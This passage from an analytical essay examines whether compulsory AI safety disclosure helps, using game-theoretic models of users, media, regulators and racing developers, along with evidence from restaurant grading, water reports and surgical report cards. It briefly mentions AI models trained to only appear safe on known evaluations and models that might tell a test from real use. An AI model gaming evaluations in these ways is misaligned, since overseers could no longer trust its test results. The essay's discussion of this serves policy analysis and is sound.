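The calculation also assumes that users can refuse an unsafe product. An employee whose company has built a chatbot into its software may not be able to, in which case she adds nothing to *g*, however much she reads about the chatbot's safety.

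### Safety makes users careless

Whether users check depends on *y*, the share of developers that are already safe. In the same example, a user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product, loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 to follow the paid source.

A user who always adopts can do better by checking only if the harm avoided is worth more than the fee and the good products that the source wrongly rejects. The source catches 90% of unsafe products, which saves 0.72 each time, and rejects 10% of safe ones, which loses 0.04 on average for each safe developer the user meets. Checking is better than always adopting when

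0.72 × (1 − *y*) − 0.04 × *y* > 0.05,

which is true while *y* is below about 88%. Beyond that, unsafe products are so rare that it makes more sense to trust everyone.

Checking is also not worthwhile when fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, because users then do better by refusing every product. Not counting the fee, a user who checks gains 0.36 on average when the developer is safe and loses 0.08 when it is unsafe. So users have a reason to check only while between 30% and 88% of developers are safe.

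In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, more successful strategies spread, as if users and developers copied others who were doing well. When half of the developers start out safe, the market cycles. As more users check, more developers make safe products. Users then stop checking because nearly every product is safe, and unsafe developers return to exploit their trust. The harm these developers cause makes checking worthwhile again.

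If 45% of developers are safe at the start and everything else is the same, the market instead collapses, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. The two limits explain how such a small difference can matter. Too few users check at first, so the share of safe developers falls. If it drops below 30% before checking has spread widely enough, users give up on AI. A developer that then made a safe product would have no customers, and a user who paid for information would find nothing worth adopting.

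To measure how often collapse occurred, the researchers tried about 1.17 million starting points, varying the mix of strategies in steps of 2%. Of these, 38.6% ended with unsafe development and no adoption. In this test, the source was right 90% of the time, safety and information each cost 0.1, and adoption was worth 0.4 to the developer and, if the product was safe, 0.4 to the user. Safety cost less than in the previous example, and only about 31% of users had to check for safe development to earn more than unsafe development. The 38.6% isn't an estimate of the probability that a real AI market will fail, because nobody knows which starting points resemble one.

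Collapse may not be permanent either. Simulated markets of 100 users and 50 developers consistently recovered, even when every developer began unsafe and every user began by refusing. Users and developers occasionally tried a new strategy at random, and a few of them doing so was enough to start the recovery.

Disclosure could help by making safety easier to check. If information were free but still only 90% accurate, checking would be worthwhile for users while between about 18% and 95% of developers were safe. The market could recover from a lower share of safe developers, and users would keep checking for longer. But they would still stop before every developer was safe, because the source's mistakes would make them miss out on good products.

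### Harm to strangers

All of this depends on unsafe products hurting the people who use them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say they modeled only the immediate user, and that wider harms would need a substantially different model. A simple change to their payoffs, not in their paper, suggests why. Suppose an unsafe product is worth 0.4 to its user, the same as a safe one, and the harm of 0.8 falls on a stranger.

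A user who always adopts now gets 0.4. A user who checks gets 0.31 on average from a safe developer, after paying the fee and missing some good products, and loses 0.01 on average when the developer is unsafe. Checking is therefore always worse. Even with a free and perfectly accurate source, a user who followed it would do no better than one who ignored it, and would do worse whenever following it meant rejecting an unsafe product that was as useful as a safe one.

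If no user checks, *g* is zero and safety never pays, however little it costs. Even if a developer published every test result in plain language, its customers would have no selfish reason to read them. Some, such as fraudsters, might use the results to find a model with weak safeguards.

Users who care about strangers could restore some of the incentive. In this example, a user whose only alternative was no product would refuse an unsafe one only if she gave harm to the stranger more than half the weight she gave harm to herself. A much smaller weight would be enough if an equally good safe product were available. If switching lowered her payoff by 0.05, the weight would need to be only one-sixteenth. Publicity about harm to third parties is therefore more likely to influence customers when a close substitute exists. The model can't be used to determine whether people actually switch for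 a stranger's sake, which is an empirical question.

### Should the media watch developers or regulators?

Someone also has to pay for the investigation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a related study by many of the same researchers, treats commentators as having their own interests. A commentator can pay to investigate and always make the right recommendation, or guess for free and sometimes be wrong. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and mistakes damage it. The study compares a market in which commentators investigate developers with one in which they investigate the regulator.

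When commentators investigate developers properly, users who follow them avoid every unsafe product. With the paper's usual values, a safe developer earns 4 from adoption and pays 0.5 for safety, while an unsafe one earns nothing, so developers choose safety. Regulators then have no unsafe products to catch and no reason to spend money on enforcement, and the market remains safe without enforcement.

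Investigating is worthwhile for the commentator if

(chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

This assumes that all users follow recommendations. If guesses are wrong half the time and the penalty is 1, any positive reward justifies an investigation that costs 0.5, but one that costs 5 is justified only if the reward is above 9. Disclosure matters even if users never read the documents, because it can make a journalist's investigation cheaper. Balabanova and colleagues likewise find that the cost of investigating is crucial, and they recommend more openness from regulators as well as developers.

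When commentators watch the regulator, users adopt AI only if they learn that regulation is effective. A lax regulator loses the benefits of adoption, such as tax revenue, so it has a reason to enforce the rules. Developers then choose safety to avoid fines. This works only if the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on regulating, and the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety. With the paper's values, the regulator gains 4 and the fine is 1.5, so the arrangement fails if regulation costs 5, and would also fail if safety cost developers 2. Watching developers directly would still work at that safety cost, because an unsafe developer would lose sales worth 4.

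These results are more optimistic than those of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues partly because users have fewer options. They can follow the commentators' recommendations or never adopt AI, but they can't ignore the recommendations and adopt anyway. In the other model, that option causes the cycles. Leaving it out matters most when an unsafe product still benefits its user. In many of the paper's calculations, an unsafe product is worth 0.8 to the user, who still gives it up when a commentator advises against it, though real users might adopt it anyway.

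Watching the regulator has one advantage when the harm falls on strangers, since a fine can reflect damage that customers don't care about. But in this model the regulator does its job to keep users' trust, and users who are indifferent to strangers wouldn't withdraw that trust if it failed to protect strangers. Someone else, such as voters, would have to hold the regulator to account.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. Four copies of the same model acted as developer, user, regulator and commentator for a single round, with the payoffs written into their instructions. As the theory predicts, the developers mostly chose safety when commentators watched them. The regulators mostly neglected enforcement even when watched, which the theory doesn't predict. The experiment shows how these models respond to a list of payoffs, so it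 is weak evidence about how companies or officials behave.

### Business customers who pay for safety

Companies that build products on a developer's model can negotiate with the developer, which ordinary users usually can't do. In Tsoy's model of these negotiations, a safer AI model earns the developer higher fees, and each firm can also add its own safety training.

The provider may still spend too little on safety. In an invented example, extra training costs it $6 million and saves each of ten firms $1 million in accidents. The total saving is $10 million, but if the provider can capture only half of this through higher fees, it collects $5 million and doesn't go ahead. The firms would willingly contribute the missing $1 million between them, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided. With twenty firms the provider would collect $10 million, so a provider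 can justify spending more on safety when its model has more customers.

Tsoy also finds that a provider earns more, and therefore invests more in safety, if it charges a flat subscription instead of a fee for each token (a small unit of text that the model processes). Firms use the model less when they pay for each token, which leaves less value to share.

Higher safety spending by a model's developer doesn't always make the final product safer. Firms that build on the model reduce their own safety training when the developer does more, so total safety stays the same until the developer's contribution exceeds what those firms would have done themselves. A developer could truthfully report that it had doubled its safety budget while the chatbots built on its model became no safer. An outsider would have to test the chatbots too to learn whether customers were better protected.

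Competition can raise or lower investment in safety. Each firm wants to be safer than its rivals because that wins it sales, so firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But fierce competition also reduces the profits that fund safety, so total investment can fall. If firms could switch providers freely, competition would push providers to cut prices until they earned nothing from serving them. Some difficulty in switching lets a provider recover what it spends on safety, but it also makes it harder for firms to leave a careless provider.

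A large bank might get a provider's test results under a confidentiality agreement, in which case public disclosure would add little to its bargaining power. A small business that can't demand the results privately has more to gain from publication.

Liability can give business customers a reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, but Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from these customers to the AI provider only raises the provider's fees to cover it. Making the provider liable for harm that nobody previously paid for would increase investment if safety training could prevent most of that harm. If training could prevent only a little, the added cost would mainly reduce profits, and the provider and its customers might invest less.

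## When can disclosure make developers less safe?

Publishing a system card could make a model more dangerous than secrecy would, because rivals and attackers can react to what they read, and managers choose which tests to run knowing that the results will be published. If customers ignore the card, that alone leaves safety roughly unchanged.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Developers who know each other's progress may cut corners to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level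 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* minus the gap in capability, so it can expect slightly less than *s* − gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

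*s* ≤ gap ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to 1. With enmity at 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 and a rival at 1.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the rival is at 0.3, the leader can be completely safe. But if each team knows only its own capability, and the maximum capability is 2, a team at 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 regardless of its rival's capability. Publishing capabilities therefore raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 90% in the close race and lowers it from 25% to zero in the uneven one.

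Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Developers are safest when they are completely ignorant, but a disclosure law can't make them forget what they know about their own models. It can only change their situation from one of the last two columns to the other, which reduces risk in the second row.

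In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and varies "decisiveness", which is how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners on safety improves a team's chances so little that even close rivals stay fairly safe, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

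The effect of disclosure on AI developers' safety therefore depends partly on whether a small lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to be highly decisive when a new technology is a version of an existing one, since developers then know what their effort will achieve. Larger versions of today's models might fit that description. But a company that releases a slightly weaker model a few months late can still sell it, so a small lead is less decisive in ordinary commercial competition than in a race with a single winner.

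The paper's historical examples offer only loose support. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States how far the Soviet Union had got, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. This shows that public information can speed up a rival, but not that it made the rival less safe. In the missile race of the same period, the harm seems to have come from secrecy. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But most of the American build-up came after that, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain all of it.

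Both models are about knowledge of capability, whereas disclosure laws are mainly meant to reveal safety effort, but in practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that results on dangerous capabilities often track an AI model's overall capability, so a competitor could learn from them that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests reporting only whether a model has crossed a threshold, and setting the threshold high.

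Disclosing safety effort could also be risky. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that was visibly more careful than gap ÷ *e* would give its rival a reason to try to overtake it. Disclosing caution helps only if rivals would prefer to match it instead of using it to get ahead.

### What would a developer need to know to stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what two firms in that position would need to know.

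In their model, each firm keeps developing a technology until it stops for good. Further development raises a firm's profits, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. The risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If a firm's rival has already stopped, the firm gains by continuing only while

growth in its profits from further development > risk of disaster,

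with both measured as rates per year. If another year of development would raise profits by 10% and the risk of disaster is 15%, it stops too. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point at which this would happen, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow.

Each firm needs to know how dangerous further development is, find out quickly when the other has stopped, and trust that the other would respond. Capability scores alone wouldn't make this possible. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the risk, but finding it out is a large part of the problem in AI. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens.

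Faster news doesn't always help, however. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If time is measured in years, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive on average:

- If it takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms may both stop at a time they both expect, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
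- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is more attractive, so each waits for the other and neither ever stops.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first can be worthwhile because a willing rival would soon follow.

The technology in this example is so dangerous that a disaster would occur after a year on average, so these delays aren't estimates for AI. But they show how a modest improvement in transparency can remove one way of coordinating without yet making another possible.

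The kind of risk also matters. Suppose the danger remains after both firms stop, as it might if copies of a dangerous model were already in many hands. A firm then stops when the growth in its profits is no more than

annual increase in risk ÷ (discount rate + current risk).

The discount rate is how much less the firm values money for each year it has to wait. Suppose it is 5%, and another year of development would add one percentage point to the annual risk. If the current risk is 5%, the firm continues only if its profits would grow by more than 0.01 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05), or 10%, so a firm expecting 8% growth stops. If the current risk is 15%, the threshold falls to 5% and the same firm continues, because it is more likely to lose everything and so has less to protect. A report that the technology is already very dangerous could therefore prolong this race, while evidence that the next model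 would add a lot of danger could end it.

In both versions, the disaster destroys the firms' own profits. If it instead killed strangers and left the firms in business, neither would have a selfish reason to stop, even if it knew the risk exactly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a rival's choices. Participants played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

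The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, they were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, with odds about 1.9 times as high in one of the main regressions. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker.

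If developers behave like the players in the experiment, disclosure could lead them to copy a rival's carelessness as well as its care. But every pair of players could see each other's choices, so the experiment didn't test whether secrecy would have been safer. The players were also risking their own payoffs, not other people's lives.

A leader may even be able to prevent a race by sharing information selectively. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement. It depends on the leader choosing what to share and with whom, which a law requiring everyone to publish the same report doesn't allow.

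### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A developer can't disclose a fault that it never finds. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 0.2 chance of finding a fault, and finding the fault is worth 10 to the developer because it can fix it in time. If the result stays private, the test is worth

0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1.

Now suppose the developer must publish any fault it finds, and that this costs a further 12 in lost sales and bad press. The test is then worth

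0.2 × (10 − 12) − 1 = −1.4.

The developer doesn't run the test, and the fault stays in the model. With these numbers, that happens whenever the developer would lose more than 5 by publishing a fault.

A duty to run the test would restore it if the developer complied. A penalty above 1.4 for reporting no test result would also restore it, because the developer would then lose less by testing. The penalty could be a fine or could come from customers who notice that the test is missing and assume the worst.

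The duty also has to specify a good test. Suppose a weaker test costs 0.5 and has only a 0.02 chance of finding the fault. It is worth 0.02 × (10 − 12) − 0.5 = −0.54 to the developer, compared with −1.4 for the good test, so a developer that only had to run some test would choose the weak one. California's SB 53 allows this because it lets large developers choose their own assessments.

The incentive not to know is weaker if the fault would come out anyway. Suppose that, without the test, outsiders would eventually find the fault with probability *q*, and the developer would suffer the same loss of 12 from bad publicity. Finding the fault through its own test then adds only 12 × (1 − *q*) to the developer's expected loss. This is below 5 if *q* is more than about 58%, so the test is once again worth running. Independent researchers can therefore encourage a company to test its own models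 if they can find the same faults, but they have little chance of doing so for a model that the company uses only internally.

Economic theory offers no simple answer to whether compulsory disclosure leads to too little testing. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, because they can profit from good news and hide bad news. Requiring sellers to disclose what they find is desirable in this model, even though it removes some of the reward for investigating. Buyers, however, may need a right to stay silent, since otherwise they might not look for useful information at all.

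Shavell's analysis seems to favour compulsory disclosure by AI developers, since they are sellers, but it concerns information about the value of the thing being sold. If a test mainly protects strangers, neither the developer nor its customers count most of the benefit. The developer could then test too little even without a disclosure rule, and the rule could discourage testing further. A developer that has watched its model throughout training also knows more about it than buyers do. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when sellers start with more knowledge than buyers, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal incentive to investigate, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better.

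In 2012, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied the argument to dangerous products. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know, but firms may learn more about the risks if they can keep bad results to themselves. Whether disclosure should be compulsory depends on which effect is larger. The choice doesn't matter if firms have to pay for all the harm their products cause, because hiding a risk then saves them no money. Such liability is hard to apply to AI because its harms are difficult to trace.

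### When effort follows the score

Disclosure can reduce safety even if a company runs every test properly and reports the results honestly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, in their work on employees who do several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured tasks discourages employees from spending time on the others, because each hour on those means giving up some of the reward. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

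Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Five work on resistance to misuse, which outsiders score, and five on monitoring the company's internal models, which isn't scored. Each engineer prevents $1 million of expected harm when working on misuse and $3 million when working on monitoring, so together they prevent $20 million. If publicity about the score leads the company to move three engineers from monitoring to misuse, the team prevents only $14 million. The company's published score improves, and may be accurate, but its models are more dangerous.

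This result depends mostly on the assumptions that the company has a fixed number of engineers and that it was already doing something useful that nobody measured. If it hired four more engineers to improve the score and left the monitoring team unchanged, the total would rise to $24 million. A company with no internal monitoring has none to cut, so publishing a misuse score is less likely to reduce its safety.

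Work on one task can also help with another. Engineers who learn to detect misuse by customers might use the same methods to monitor internal models. Rewarding one task would then improve both.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the rewards for measurable tasks when other important tasks can't be measured, or giving the two kinds of task to different people. An AI company could give its monitoring team a separate budget, so that managers couldn't easily use that team's engineers to improve a published score. Outsiders could also measure more things, though they may never be able to measure some of them well, such as how seriously staff take a warning.

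Developers can also train for the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that widely available safety evaluations could produce models that only appear to behave well. The score would then be misleading, whereas in the example of the ten engineers it was correct but covered only part of the company's work. Tests that the developer hasn't seen would help with misleading scores, but they wouldn't return the three engineers to monitoring. Some car makers and hospitals adapted to published measures in similar ways.

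### Does publishing capabilities speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped set up the evaluation team that became METR, defended openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks and results, descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design if these were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this would attract investment and could speed up AI development. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

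Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding of AI could reduce risk by tens of percent, though he didn't derive the figure from data. He expected this benefit because people underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is weak won't protect the weights properly, and it may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities.

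His main argument about speed is that information educates outsiders more than it accelerates insiders. Researchers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, while officials and the public don't. The companies pushing hardest were also short of computing power and trained staff already, so more enthusiasm would bring them only a little more progress.

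He also argued that slower progress later would offset some of the acceleration, because developers can't make the same easy improvement twice. He guessed that speeding up progress on AI agents by one day now would slow it by half a day later, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. He thought a later day was worth perhaps twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study. On those figures, the half day gained later would be worth as much as the day lost now. He considered later days worth considerably more than that for policy work, which would make the acceleration a net gain there.

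If only a fifth of each day lost early were regained later, a later day would have to be worth five times as much as an earlier one to make up for the loss. The calculation for agents also assumed that developers were neglecting them. Companies now sell agents as major products, so publishing results about agents probably brings forward fewer easy improvements than it would have in 2023. The argument that outsiders have more to learn than insiders doesn't depend on whether developers are neglecting agents.

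Christiano said his post wasn't a complete or convincing case, and he had encouraged the evaluation project whose openness he was defending. He was also mostly concerned with AI escaping human control. The case for withholding information is stronger when the danger is deliberate misuse, because an attacker may be among the outsiders who learn the most from disclosure.

Disclosing test methods can help people misuse AI. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, evaluators often have to draw the ability out of it, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a criminal could use the same techniques on a similar model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that research on AI's ability to attack a country's digital infrastructure can require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. It also warns that safety research shared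 between rival states could advance dangerous capabilities.

Technical details can help competitors more directly than test scores do. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that must solve one research problem before starting the next. A firm that publishes its solution gets credit for it but lets its rival start on the second problem too. In the model, firms publish early successes and hide later ones, when the rival may be about to give up. The paper isn't about safety, and a typical test result doesn't solve a competitor's next research problem. The worry about helping competitors applies more to the agent designs that Christiano was willing to publish than to a statement that a model can complete a certain task.

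Secrecy also has risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. Christiano thought that limiting public understanding could be catastrophic, so evaluators couldn't assume by default that silence was safe.

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail to publish. A developer could announce that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon without publishing the prompts that revealed it. Legislators would learn about the problem, and attackers would learn much less than they would from the prompts. But without the prompts, readers would find it harder to judge whether the test was any good, which is one reason to give the full results to a regulator or auditor and a shorter version to the public.

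## Did published safety information protect customers in other industries?

Diners, patients, drivers and households with tap water have a selfish reason to care about the safety of what they buy, so if publishing safety information works anywhere, it should work for them. The evidence that it protects them is weaker than the best-known early study suggested. Sellers often respond to a published measure, but it is much harder to show that their customers became safer.

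### A letter in the restaurant window

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the results of their health inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A restaurant that scored at least 90 out of 100 received a card with an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. Cards for lower scores showed the number. Each city within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and until it did, restaurants there received a card but didn't have to show it.

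*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) tracked restaurants' hygiene inspection scores and revenue from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't change when their scores did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with the average revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A meant nearly $15,000 more a year than before.

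Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie caution that this small difference may not support the theory of unravelling, because restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. Unravelling was far from complete in Maricopa County, Arizona, which adopted voluntary grade cards in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade being posted online.

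Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the county introduced the cards, an unusually large number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The county began issuing cards to all restaurants at once, so the estimated rise in scores depends mostly on comparing the same restaurants before and after.

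Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital records. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. They used a version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a similar group that is not. They also compared foodborne illness with digestive disorders that don't come from food. They concluded that compulsory cards had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

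Many local governments found this result persuasive. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since Jin and Leslie published their study. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

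### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result too, and hoped to measure the same effect in an experiment in Seattle. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that they would have difficulty detecting even a 20% fall, so they wondered why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26, covering most of the period from 1983 to 2009. They also collected data on the foodborne illnesses that California requires doctors and laboratories to report. These reports are much more common than hospital admissions. In Los Angeles, salmonella caused an average of 213 admissions a year in the late 1990s, but laboratories confirmed 1,701 cases.

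The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Its main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, just after the peak, and Northern California had no such outbreak. So when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grade cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, the rate of salmonella illness fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

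Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the same calculation to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. With the original method, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was a fall of roughly 27% in Los Angeles and 24% in the other counties.

They also found a mistake in the original statistical model. The changes in hospital admissions after the cards were introduced show the effect of this mistake. These figures are changes in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

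| | Foodborne illness | Other digestive disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Rest of Southern California | −0.19 | +0.09 |

Los Angeles did no better than its neighbours on foodborne illness, so the estimated effect of the cards should be close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's model used a single trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles, in effect replacing the neighbours' −0.19 for foodborne illness and +0.09 for other disorders with their average, −0.05. This made both the fall in foodborne illness and the rise in other disorders in Los Angeles look unusually large. Together, these two errors produced an apparent effect of −0.28, a fall of about 24%.

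Correcting the model shrinks the estimate for compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20 if the comparison is still with the rest of California, and the smaller estimate is still statistically significant. The estimate is close to zero when the comparison is with the rest of Southern California. It also becomes small and statistically insignificant when the count of foodborne illness includes campylobacter, a common infection that Jin and Leslie left out.

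In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen markedly in Los Angeles compared with northern and central California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have reduced illness in neighbouring counties too.

In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) find it implausible that the benefit spread from Los Angeles across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit all of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. A benefit that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and most strongly. But admissions fell by similar amounts across the region, and they had been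 falling since the outbreak peaked in 1994.

The outbreak is the better explanation, but this doesn't prove that grade cards had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues say that the improved methods can't reliably detect even substantial effects. In their corrected comparison with Southern California over the original five years, the estimated effect of compulsory cards is zero, with a standard error of 0.10. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 18% or a rise of up to about 22%. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Diners seem to have rewarded good grades, which gave restaurants a reason to earn them, but we don't know whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

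### Water suppliers without competitors

In 1996 Congress began requiring American community water suppliers to report to their customers each year on water quality, including any violations of drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers. Those serving between 501 and 9,999 could publish it in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request.

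Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports led larger suppliers to cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. According to their summary of the research, these suppliers had previously averaged about one violation every two years, so a 40% reduction would prevent roughly one violation per supplier every five years.

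Customers could hardly have caused this by switching suppliers, because almost every water supplier is a local monopoly. A household that dislikes its water can move house, which is expensive, or buy bottled water to drink. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) calculate in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use. Even if every customer drank only bottled water, the supplier would keep nearly all its sales.

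Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was a more likely explanation, though they didn't test this directly. Residents who read about a violation can complain to local officials, and a supplier that expects complaints may fix its problems first. The researchers doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, since suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state.

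The later study casts doubt on the political explanation. Baker and colleagues used national data on more than 46,000 systems from 1990 to 2001, and matched suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it. They found that disclosure reduced health violations by about a third, and that the improvement lasted at least four years. But whether suppliers disclosed mattered more than how they did it, and the evidence that mailing reports had an additional effect was less robust. If fear of angry residents drove the improvement, mailing a report to every household should probably have had more effect than publishing a newspaper notice.

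The response also did not vary with customers' income, other demographic characteristics or political affiliation. Baker and colleagues therefore consider political pressure unlikely. They now favour the explanation that measuring and reporting violations led suppliers to improve their own processes, which two of them had earlier doubted. But they had no data on those processes, and political pressure remains possible, because a manager might fear being known for unsafe water whatever the residents' income or politics.

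The main weakness of both studies is that they count violations, which a supplier can reduce without making the water safer. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in up to 5% of samples. A supplier that finds bacteria in 3 of 50 samples (6%) has broken the rule. If it takes 10 more samples at its cleanest sites and they all pass, the share falls to 5% and it complies. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid violations, but Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally because the necessary records were on paper.

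Adding more disinfectant kills more microbes, but it also produces chemicals that may cause cancer. A supplier might therefore reduce the violations that worry its customers most by increasing a risk they notice less. Baker and colleagues also checked for this kind of evasion and found no sign of it.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. These report cards gave hospitals and surgeons a reason to operate more safely, but also to avoid patients who were likely to die.

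Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk of death, and 10 very sick ones, each with an 11% risk. On average, 2 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon turns the sick patients away, the published death rate falls from 2% to 1%, although the operation is no safer for anyone. If the sick patients' risk of death without surgery is 20%, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises from 2 to 2.9.

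The states tried to prevent this by adjusting the death rates for how sick the patients were. But doctors can see signs of frailty that the official records leave out, so surgeons can still lower their adjusted death rates by avoiding frail patients.
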